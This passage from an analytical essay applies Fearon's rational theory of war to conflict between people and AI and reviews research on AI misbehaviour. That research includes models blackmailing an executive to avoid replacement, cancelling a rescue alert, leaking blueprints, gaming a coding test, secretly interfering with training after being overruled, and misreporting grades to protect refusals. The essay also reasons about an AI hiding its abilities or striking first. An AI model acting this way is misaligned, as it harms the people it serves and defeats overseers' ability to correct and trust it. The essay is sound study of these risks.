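Gawdat also argues from nature. He told Thought Economics that the most intelligent being on Earth is life itself, which creates "with abundance, not with scarcity". He says life doesn't kill the tigers so that the deer can survive, but makes more of both. On the website of his publisher, Pan Macmillan, he predicts that a superior intelligence will also favor abundance and life. This is an odd example, because tigers live by killing deer, and each deer can still be in danger even when deer are abundant.

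The larger problem is that "minimum waste" is a standard for choosing how to reach a goal, not for choosing the goal itself. A pest controller who hates waste will use the smallest dose that kills every rat. Gawdat seems to recognize this, since he also told Thought Economics that an AI trying to solve climate change without people's interests in mind would start by getting rid of humans. In that interview, he hoped that people would raise AI as they would a child, so that it loved them. That hope depends mostly on AI caring about people and very little on its efficiency.

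Kornetzke relies more on the dangers of war, asking why a machine would take the "unbounded risk" of fighting more than eight billion people over one planet when nearly everything else within its reach is empty. He also argues that pessimists who imagine a machine inventive enough to defeat every government should imagine it inventive enough to find a way around the conflict. He compares this to the relationship between plants and fungi, which have exchanged nutrients for hundreds of millions of years without caring about each other. He suggests that a machine interested in knowledge would no more destroy the biosphere than burn the only copy of a library that took four billion years to write.

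The demand for consistency is fair against anyone who thinks extermination is certain. But invention can also make attacks easier, as it did in whaling. The library argument is weaker, because a machine that wanted only the information could copy the books and would then have no use for the building.

Another argument is that an AI would not destroy the industry it depends on. Its chips, electricity and spare parts come from mines, factories and power stations that people run, so a machine that killed those people would soon stop working. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* makes a similar argument. It argues that AI would do best in the cold vacuum of space, and that humans and the materials they extract are almost the only reasons for it to be on Earth. Even a fairly dim AI might therefore prefer to turn people into its minions.

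The same article claims that an AI would have many trivially easy ways to eliminate humanity. If that is true, the machine would lose little by attacking except its human workers, and an AI that planned ahead would have a reason to build robots to replace them.

### Why wars happen anyway

The central puzzle of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is why humans fight even though they know war is wasteful. Fearon, a political scientist, pointed out that after any war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting.

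One common explanation for war is that leaders are irrational. Another is that they enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Gawdat's explanation resembles the second, since he blames lenders and arms manufacturers who profit from replacing used weapons. Neither explanation seriously weakens the claim that violence is inefficient, because a superior machine might be perfectly rational and would presumably bear its own losses. Fearon examined the harder case, in which two rational parties bear all the losses of a war and still fight.

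Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.7, and the winner takes everything. War costs A 10 and B 20.

- Fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A.
- Fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to B.

A will refuse any offer below 60, and B will refuse any offer below 10. Any split that gives A between 60 and 90 is therefore better for both of them than war. Fearon calls this set of settlements the bargaining range. It is 30 wide, which is exactly the sum of what the two sides would lose by fighting. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the costs c_A and c_B are shares of the prize, the range runs from

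p − c_A to p + c_B,

although A can never get more than the whole prize.

So the efficiency claim is partly right. As long as both sides lose something by fighting, there is a peaceful settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon's proof assumes that the sides know there is one true probability of victory, that neither enjoys gambling, and that the prize is divisible. Some prizes aren't divisible, such as a throne claimed by two princes. But Fearon thinks that parties can usually get around this with money, concessions on other issues or a lottery. He notes that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

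An AI's survival may seem indivisible, since people either delete a program or they don't. But people could still compromise with the AI by running it on fewer computers, or by storing it and promising to restart it later. The second option depends on people keeping their promise.

### Peace on the stronger side's terms

A peaceful settlement need not be generous. If A is sure to win and loses nothing by fighting, war is worth 100 to A, so A will accept nothing less than the whole prize. The table shows how B's prospects shrink as A becomes stronger. The figures in the first row come from Fearon's example, in which the two sides are equal.

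| A's chance of winning | Cost of war to A | Least that A will accept | Most that B can hope to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 70% | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 95% | 2 | 93 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory, also argues that even a country almost certain to win a war would rather settle than fight, but will want a settlement that reflects its overwhelming advantage. If the dispute is over the Earth's land and energy, people could lose nearly all of both without any violence. Several alternatives on Kornetzke's list, such as manipulating humanity, would have the same result.

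The table also shows a conflict between the reassuring argument's premises about fear and waste. If nobody can hurt a machine, it has nothing to fear, but it also loses very little by attacking. So the less a machine has to fear, the less reason it has to avoid violence as wasteful. The remaining loss is damage to things it wants to keep. That could be large if the machine needs human industry, but it is no reason to avoid an attack that leaves the machinery intact.

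### Hidden strength

If a settlement always exists, something must stop the parties from finding it or relying on it. Fearon argues that only two explanations work well for fully rational parties. One is private information that each side has a reason to misrepresent.

Suppose A still believes it would win with probability 0.7, but B has a secret weapon and believes A's chance is only 0.3. War is worth 60 to A, as before, but it is now worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 to B. Together they demand 110 from a prize of 100, so they can't agree.

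B could tell A about the weapon, but A would have little reason to believe it, because B would make the same claim without a weapon to get a better deal. Proving the claim can destroy the advantage. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia refused to compromise because its leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved, but explaining how they planned to win would have made victory less likely. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would have the same problem, since engineers would fix the flaw as soon as the AI demonstrated it.

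The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applied the theory to machines in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which concerns AI with broadly human abilities. He thinks information failures are especially likely here because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret its inner workings, and because the two sides would analyze the same information differently. This last problem might cause a war, but Fearon would not count that war as fully rational, because he assumes that rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate.

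Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests one reason for optimism, which is that advanced AIs might be much better than humans at revealing private information and making credible commitments. For example, an AI could make copies of itself for the other side to inspect. This might work well between two AIs, but it would help humans only if they could understand what they were inspecting, which Goldstein sees as the difficulty.

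The ability to make binding commitments can also backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents that commit to accepting only certain settlements and to punishing anyone who refuses them. If two agents do this without knowing what the other has committed to, their demands may be incompatible, in which case neither can back down to avoid a conflict.

Explanations of this kind can help identify what makes war more likely, but they predict particular wars poorly. *War Is in the Error Term*, which examines Fearon's theory, argues that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The same would presumably be true of a dispute with an AI.

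### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, applies even to parties that know everything about each other. It arises when one side will later have a reason to break a deal that nobody can enforce.

Suppose that people and an AI are dividing resources worth 100 in each of two periods. People would win a war now with probability 0.7 at a cost of 20, and the winner would keep everything in both periods. Fighting now is therefore worth

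0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120

to them. If they wait, the AI will become strong enough to leave them nothing in the second period. Even if it gives them everything in the first, peace is worth at most 100 to them. They do better by striking first.

Yet both sides would prefer a deal. If the AI would also lose 20 by fighting, war now is worth only 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to it. If it instead let people keep the whole of the first period and 40 in the second, people would get 140 instead of 120, and the AI would get 60 instead of 40. But when the second period comes, the AI will be able to keep the 40, and no court or police force will be strong enough to stop it. People can foresee this, so they reject the offer. An AI that always kept its promises could avoid this problem, provided people could tell that it would keep them.

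The result depends on people having a good chance of winning now. At 60 percent, fighting would be worth exactly 100, the same as accepting everything in the first period and losing the second. Below that, they would do better not to fight. War is a danger when people are still likely to win but expect their advantage to disappear.

The AI would rather wait because it is getting stronger, but it may not be able to if it foresees that people are about to attack. It could hide its growing abilities, slow their growth, or attack first. If surprise raised its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5, fighting would be worth 80 to it instead of 40. This could happen without either side wanting the other to suffer, and any harm would be a means to another end.

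Fearon illustrates the advantage of surprise with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. In his model, no peaceful settlement is stable if striking first changes the odds of winning by more than the combined costs of war. With the costs of 10 and 20 used earlier, the change would have to exceed 30 percentage points. If A wins 85 percent of the time when it strikes first and 50 percent when B does, A needs at least 75 to stay peaceful and B needs at least 30, for a total of 105 when only 100 is available.

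Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every stable settlement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of striking first, they didn't reason that no settlement could hold. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more dangerous. Preventive wars, fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger, seem to him more common. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's opinion that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one.

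Such a war could also be fought between countries over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to countries racing to build a superintelligence. It argues that the risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem. A country about to gain a decisive advantage can't easily convince its rivals that it won't use it.

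### Is this fear?

The people in the two-period example attack because they expect to lose everything if they don't. Hobbes would have called this diffidence. A defender of the insecurity claim can say that the case fits the first premise well, because the attackers are threatened and about to become inferior. The same applies to an AI that attacks because it expects to be attacked.

But, as with the coffee robot, nothing in the calculation represents an emotion. "Fear" here would mean giving a high probability to a future loss, which a calm planner could do. In this example the estimate is also correct. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side grows more nervous because it thinks the other is nervous. Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell denied that such a spiral could occur between rational adversaries. Even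 if Powell is right, preventive war remains possible, because it requires only that one side correctly sees its position getting worse.

If fear is an emotion, this kind of attack can happen without it, and the premise that hostility comes from fear or inferiority can explain the attack only by the attackers' loss of strength. If fear is an accurate judgment that one is in danger, the premise may survive, but a superior mind can have such fear whenever someone is able to switch that mind off. More intelligence would help it dismiss imaginary threats and notice real ones sooner.

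A more capable agent might not do less harm, despite what the efficiency claim suggests. Better judgment should prevent wars that result from misreading an opponent's strength, but a rapid rise in capability creates the commitment problem. Goldstein therefore expects sudden jumps in AI abilities to make credible bargains harder. He also cites a lack of focal points, which are obvious places for both sides to stop. Two armies may halt at a river without discussing it, but people and AIs have no history of such limits.

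### The legal position of an AI

In Fearon's examples, neither side can turn to a court. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts AIs in much the same position. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. The company will often want to, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent.

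Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein focus mainly on AIs of "moderate power", which could do serious harm but couldn't be sure of winning a war. They argue that such an AI would have reason to attack both to stop people from shutting it down or changing its goals and to take the resources people use. It would regard computing power spent on human goals as wasted, just as a company regards computing power spent on the AI's own goals.

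An AI would still want resources even if nobody threatened it, so removing its fear would remove only one of its reasons to attack. Gawdat's principle could also count against humans, because what counts as waste depends on the goal, and an AI that wanted to avoid waste might consider humans wasteful.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between people and an AI as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it and taking total control of it, and attacks by the AI include anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

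| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and each get 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. Gawdat describes the race to develop AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States must build it because China might, so he evidently accepts that intelligent parties can end up with a result that none of them wants.

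The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would have a reason to break the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of conflict to resolve. The model also treats all people as one player and all AIs as another. But they point out that a company gets the benefits of shutting down an AI, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. This resembles the case Fearon set aside, in which a leader benefits from a war while others suffer the harm.

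### Legal rights as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening an AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would work on its own, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful, and people would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

One proposal is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the destroyed side couldn't sue. But people and AIs could make many small deals, such as trading computing power for a cure for a disease. Each deal would leave both sides better off, and an attacker would lose the benefits of all future deals.

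Suppose trade adds 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Peace is then worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful partner, so neither side has a reason to start a war. Mutual attack is still stable, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack than to do nothing. Trade makes peace possible, but each side still needs some confidence that the other won't attack.

Fearon argues that repeated dealings can't secure cooperation between gunslingers, because a dead man can't retaliate for being shot. This suggests an objection to Salib and Goldstein's remedy, but they can answer that the remedy doesn't depend on retaliation. Unlike a gunslinger, who loses nothing when his rival dies, a shopkeeper who shoots a customer loses the customer's business. This is a good answer as long as the customer has something the shopkeeper wants and can't take by killing him.

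The answer becomes weaker if the AI keeps getting stronger. In the two-period example, people will wait only if they can count on at least 20 in the second period. Trade could provide that if the AI still needed their work by then. Salib and Goldstein expect this need to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. But they accept that a "high-power" AI might need nothing from people and run no risk by attacking them. Their remedy is for AIs that are still vulnerable, so it offers little protection against the kind the reassuring argument describes, which is superior to people and has no reason to fear them.

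Property rights could also make conflict more likely, because an AI that earned money could buy more computing power and become stronger sooner, giving people more reason to attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein say that the rights they propose would not solve every problem, and they also consider placing legal duties directly on AIs. They argue that such duties presuppose the rights. A fine, for example, deters only someone who has money to lose. They also say that banning dangerous AIs until people know how to make them safe might be wise if it were feasible, but they see many political and practical barriers.

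Two other proposals in Goldstein's earlier paper address Fearon's explanations directly. Better measurement of AI capabilities would reduce private information, and a cap on improvements would limit the shift in power. In the two-period example, a cap would be enough if it left people with a 40 percent chance of winning a war in the second period at a cost of 20. Fighting then would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to them, so the AI would have to leave them that much to avoid a war. Goldstein also suggests designing AIs to be similar to humans and letting them take part in democratic politics. Similarity might make an AI easier to understand, but people who understand one another well have fought many wars.

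## Blackmail tests: does something like fear drive a model's hostility?

Fearon's arithmetic doesn't include emotions, but it is less clear whether language models have something like them. Researchers can look inside a model for something that corresponds to fear, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model becomes more hostile. Two Anthropic experiments come close to testing the premise directly. One varied whether a model was under threat, and the other varied the model's internal state.

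### The email agent

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published a study with Anthropic on "agentic misalignment", their term for an AI agent deliberately harming the organization it works for to protect itself or its goal. They tested 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic.

In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an agent that handles email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. In some versions, its instructions give it the primary goal of serving American interests. It reads in the company's email that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 p.m. that day and install a replacement with different goals, and that he is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail. VentureBeat quotes a message in which Claude, Anthropic's model, threatened to send details of the affair to Johnson's wife and the board unless he canceled the wipe.

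Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. A chart reproduced on Willison's weblog also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 95 percent, with 100 runs per model.

The reasoning the models wrote before acting reads as planning. GPT-4.5 concluded that its best move was to use Johnson's personal situation as leverage. Grok 3 Beta called the plan risky and unethical, then went ahead. Neither expressed a wish to see Johnson suffer, so on this evidence the harm was a means to an end. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces a model's behavior, but the threats also fit this interpretation, since each offered to keep the affair secret if Johnson backed down. Lawfare likewise explains the behavior by the threat of replacement and the incentives it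 creates, without claiming that the models have real intentions.

### A threat, a conflict of goals, or both

Alex had two possible reasons to act. Someone was about to shut it down, and the company was abandoning the goal Alex had been given. Lynch and his colleagues also tested each reason separately. If only threatened models did harm, the premise that hostility requires fear would look fairly strong.

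| Situation | What the models did |
| --- | --- |
| Threat of replacement and conflict of goals | Blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs, for the models named above |
| Threat of replacement only | Many still blackmailed him |
| Conflict of goals only | All 16 leaked confidential documents in at least some runs |
| Neither | Almost never let an executive die, in a separate test that excluded models that did so more than 1 percent of the time |

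A different scenario tested a conflict of goals alone. The model worked for a military contractor and had access to defense blueprints, and the contractor's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Nobody planned to replace the model, but all 16 models tested sometimes leaked the blueprints. The models therefore did deliberate harm even without a threat of replacement.

A defender of the premise could reply that the company did threaten something the model wanted. But that stretches "threat" to cover any obstacle to a goal, much as calling the hired killer insecure stretched the meaning of "insecure."

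The Decoder reports that many models chose blackmail even when the researchers told them that a newer, better-performing model with the same goals would replace them. This is harder to explain, because the coffee robot would have no reason to resist a replacement that would still bring the coffee. A common justification was distrust of the replacement, which would still give a model a reason to protect its goal. Other models wrote that self-preservation was critical, which looks more like a drive picked up from human writing than a calculation about the task.

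Some of the evidence on models with neither reason comes from a more extreme scenario, in which Johnson is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most models canceled it when his death would prevent their replacement. The researchers also ran a control in which the model had no reason to want him dead, and they dropped from the results every model that canceled the alert in more than 1 percent of those runs. The remaining models therefore probably weren't canceling it by mistake. But the control can't show that models never do harm without a reason, because the researchers excluded the ones that seemed to.

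There is also some evidence on the other side. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Gomez adapted the blackmail scenario and tested ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used sensitive information coercively even though nobody had threatened them and their goals did not conflict with the company's. Gomez's main result was that the average rate of blackmail fell from about 39 percent to about 1 percent when the models could take their concerns to an outside party.

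That is decent evidence that intelligent agents avoid harm when they have a better option. Anthropic found the same tendency, since its researchers had to close off the ethical options before the models turned to harmful ones. But whether a better option exists depends on the situation, and instructions may have worked less well than an alternative would have. When the researchers told models not to jeopardize human safety or use personal affairs as leverage, one model's blackmail rate fell from 96 percent to 37 percent.

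More capable models did not reliably do less harm. Among Claude models in the server-room test, Sonnet 3.6 canceled the alert in 93 percent of runs, Sonnet 3.7 in none, Sonnet 4 in 22 percent, and the larger Opus 4 in 65 percent.

### How to find an emotion in a model

These tests show what models did under threat, but not whether anything like fear led them to do it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for states like fear inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. The researchers looked for a pattern in those numbers for each emotion and called this pattern an emotion vector.

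1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its internal numbers over each story, skipping the opening, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
4. They averaged the results for all stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
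5. They removed patterns that also vary in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model had only two internal numbers. If they averaged (5, 2) in the desperate stories and (3, 2) across all emotions, the "desperate" vector would be

(5, 2) − (3, 2) = (2, 0).

The second number is the same in both cases, so it drops out. The vector keeps only what sets desperate stories apart.

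A vector made this way might merely detect emotional words, so the researchers tested it on text that didn't name the emotion. The "afraid" vector responded to a user who wrote that someone was breaking into their apartment and their phone was nearly dead. In another test, a user said they had taken the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the dose. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, so the model must have been responding to what the number meant.

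To find out whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers used steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's internal numbers while it runs:

x′ = x + s·v

Here x is the model's activity, v is the emotion vector and s is the strength. In the two-number model with s = 0.5, activity of (3, 2) becomes (4, 2), which is closer to the desperate stories. A negative s pushes the model away from the emotion.

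The researchers first tried this on preferences. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and the researchers used its choices to rate the activities the way chess players are rated from their games. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, vectors more strongly associated with liking an activity also tended to increase that liking more when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices and don't just accompany them.

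In April 2026, Hong repeated this part of the work on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model whose weights are public. Nine of his 11 checks succeeded, but steering affected behavior differently. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* notes that Anthropic released no code and studied a single model that outsiders can't inspect. There is therefore some independent evidence that emotion vectors exist, but the blackmail results depend on Anthropic's own work.

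### Steering blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes how an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 responded to the blackmail scenario. The "desperate" vector first tracked the executive's desperation, becoming active while the model read emails in which he begged a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. When the model began writing its response, the vector shifted to representing the desperation of Alex, the character the model was playing. It spiked as the model noted that it had seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, and fell when the model went back to ordinary email.

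Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering it toward desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to zero.

| Emotion vector | Change | Effect on blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- |
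| Desperate | Increased | More blackmail |
| Calm | Increased | Less blackmail |
| Calm | Reduced | Extreme responses, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" |
| Angry | Moderately increased | More blackmail |
| Angry | Strongly increased | The model told the whole company about the affair |
| Nervous | Reduced | More blackmail |

The results for desperation and calm fit fairly well with the premise that hostility comes from fear. A desperate agent expects a disaster and sees few ways out, which is close to being afraid, and a calm agent is roughly what defenders of the premise imagine a superior mind to be. The drop to zero is the best evidence for the premise in either study, because it suggests this model would not have blackmailed anyone in these scenarios if it had been calm enough. But adding calm may also have changed other things, such as how urgently the model acted.

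The result for "nervous" points the other way, since turning it down made blackmail more likely. Anthropic's account gives no steering result for "afraid", so "nervous" is the closest emotion to fear in the table. Anthropic suggests that the model became bolder because it had lost its hesitation. Nervousness about getting caught may likewise keep a clerk who is desperate for money from stealing. Fear of losing something can drive an agent to attack, but a machine with no fear at all would also lack the fear of consequences that can hold it back.

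Steering toward anger also had an unexpected effect. The model told everyone about the affair, which gave up its leverage and any chance of stopping the shutdown. In a person, this would look like spite, which means wanting someone else to lose even if you lose too. It is the only result here that resembles malice more than instrumental harm, but strong steering can disrupt a model's planning, so the model may simply have made a bad move.

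Desperation also made Claude more likely to cheat in a programming test, where there was nobody to be hostile to. Claude had to write a program that passed a set of checks, but no honest solution could pass them all. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the lists in the checks had a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and wrote a program that passed but would fail on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the program passed the checks. Steering toward desperation increased this kind of cheating, and steering toward calm reduced it.

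Desperation may therefore make a model more willing to take any way out, whether or not it hurts someone. Blackmail would then be one example of corner-cutting and would not require any ill will toward the executive.

The model's tone was a poor guide to its state. When it was less calm, it cheated amid outbursts in capital letters and celebrated when the checks passed. When it was more desperate, it cheated just as much, but its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical.

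### Is it really an emotion?

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion makes the model behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. The Transmitter compares this to the way people speak of a laptop's memory without thinking that the laptop reminisces when it retrieves a stored photograph.

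The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the functional term claims too much. In their view, emotion involves both interpreting a situation in light of one's concerns and reorganizing how one responds to it. A frightened man's attention narrows, his decisions speed up and his body prepares to run, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence that Claude does this kind of interpreting, but they argue that its emotion vectors affect its output only as any other feature of the context would. They also point out that brain scans have not shown a consistent pattern for each human emotion, so a consistent "fear" pattern in a model looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like being afraid.

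Sofroniew and colleagues accept part of this. They found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, since the vectors mostly track whatever emotion matters for the next few words. But a language model can look back at its earlier text, and they argue it could keep track of a character's emotions that way. Whether this counts as a sustained change in how the model responds depends partly on definitions.

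Neither side of the dispute supports the claim that a fearless machine would be harmless. If the "desperate" vector counts as something like fear, the experiment shows that such a state can cause hostile acts. The premise makes the stronger claim that hostile acts require such a state. If Goldenberg and Gross are right, the model blackmailed someone without having any emotion, and the premise is false unless "fear" can mean something that isn't an emotion.

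### Artificial scenarios and suspected tests

The scenarios were contrived, with the affair, the shutdown and the deadline placed close together in a small set of emails. The 2025 researchers worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after Chekhov's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must eventually go off. A model that has learned how stories work may assume that it is meant to use the affair. At the time, the researchers knew of no model that had behaved this way in real use.

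The rates also depend heavily on the details of the test. In Hryszko's simplified version of the scenario, where the model replied only once, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail or other coercion in 2 percent of 200 runs, compared with 96 percent in the original study. He suggests that developers may have corrected the behavior since the original study and that his version put less pressure on the models. The original figures therefore show what these models could do under pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often the models would do it in a real office.

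Some models also suspected that they were in a test. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in one, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it decided the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those in which it decided the situation was a test. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, which would be worrying. Or it may be more likely to describe the situation as real once it has started toward blackmail. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers didn't control what the model believed.

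Hryszko varied what the model was told about its colleagues, which makes his experiment a useful test of whether insecurity matters. In every version, the company planned to replace the model. One version added that the model's colleagues had trusted its judgment for 18 months. Another added that they doubted AI and that the model's job depended on an upcoming review.

| What the model was told | Coercion by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
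| --- | --- |
| Neutral facts about the company | 41.5% |
| Its colleagues trust it | 19.0% |
| Its colleagues doubt it | 37.5% |

As the insecurity claim would predict, trust cut coercion by more than half even though the threat was the same. But distrust did not increase coercion, and the small decrease could be due to chance. That counts against the simple rule that more insecurity means more hostility, although distrust may add little insecurity when a model already faces shutdown. The other three models in the experiment used coercion too rarely to show a clear effect.

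### Stories about AI

A deeper objection is that the models were playing a role. Their training data included many stories about cornered machines that turn on their makers, and the researchers put them in a similar situation. The Next Web (2026) describes this as perhaps the simplest explanation, since it requires only that the model learned a pattern and the test matched it.

Anthropic now largely agrees. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying it believes the behavior originally came from online text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with a user, with almost no examples of an agent using tools to carry out tasks. The model treated the email scenario as the start of a dramatic story and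 drew on what it had learned earlier about how an AI in such a story behaves.

In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research. It did so less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, presumably because safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves. The researchers also trained models on new stories about AIs that act well, and misbehavior fell even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In one case, training on a large set of these stories, along with documents about Claude's principles, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

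This is good evidence that stories influence how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because good examples might help whatever the original cause was. Thrillers and news reports about humans also describe many desperate people who resort to blackmail, and a model could have learned it from them.

The behavior can still be harmful if it is role-play, because an agent playing a blackmailer in a real office would actually send the email. But role-play does change the likely motive. The model may resist shutdown because its character would, rather than to protect a goal like the coffee robot's. Emotion vectors are consistent with this account. Anthropic says they come from the model's early training on human text, where the model would also have learned what desperate characters tend to do.

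### Later models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. For some of them, this is weak evidence about their general character, because Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. That training nearly eliminated blackmail by Sonnet 4.5, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

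Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior worked better than only showing it good behavior. Training Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI turned down a similar temptation reduced misbehavior only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also discussed the values behind the refusal, it fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user on an ethical dilemma worked just as well, even though the AI itself faced no temptation.

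They also wrote about 12,000 stories in which a character sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays composed in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the training reduced blackmail and similar misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This fits the steering results for calm, but the researchers aren't sure that the composure caused the reduction, because any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

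The improvement came from deliberate training, not just greater intelligence, so it doesn't show that more capable models become peaceful by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations.

### Objections instead of threats

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for such situations in newer models. In one fictional scenario, an AI company is about to train a model in a way that the AI agent running the experiment considers wrong, because the training might remove the model's ability to say that it withdraws consent. The agent has objected, and its colleagues have overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and kept this secret in 11 of them. Most of the other 11 models also interfered in some runs, but with one exception they always told the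 team.

Claude models showed a related tendency when grading another AI's behavior. They read records in which a model had refused an order on ethical grounds, and had to say whether it had followed the order. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6 percent of the time when it learned that an honest "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and 16.7 percent of the time when an honest answer would protect the refusals.

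Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately adjusted the scenarios to find failures, so the rates are not estimates of everyday behavior. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also included a suspicion that the scenario was a test. But even with no threat of replacement, these models acted against the people they worked for, apparently because they thought they were right. Idealism is the closest match among Baumeister's roots of human cruelty, although the models' aims were often decent and the harm was much milder.

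A defender of the premise might suspect that some emotion was involved here too. This has a little support, since Anthropic found that the "angry" vector became active when a user asked Claude to help exploit young people with low incomes. But anger on someone else's behalf is neither fear nor a sense of inferiority, and a more powerful machine would not obviously have less of it.

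## Models that voice hatred

According to the rival account, an AI can do serious harm without malice, but this leaves open whether one could be malicious anyway. Chatbots have produced threats and hateful rants since at least 2023, often when doing so served no purpose, although the best-known early cases have fairly ordinary explanations.

### Bing and Grok

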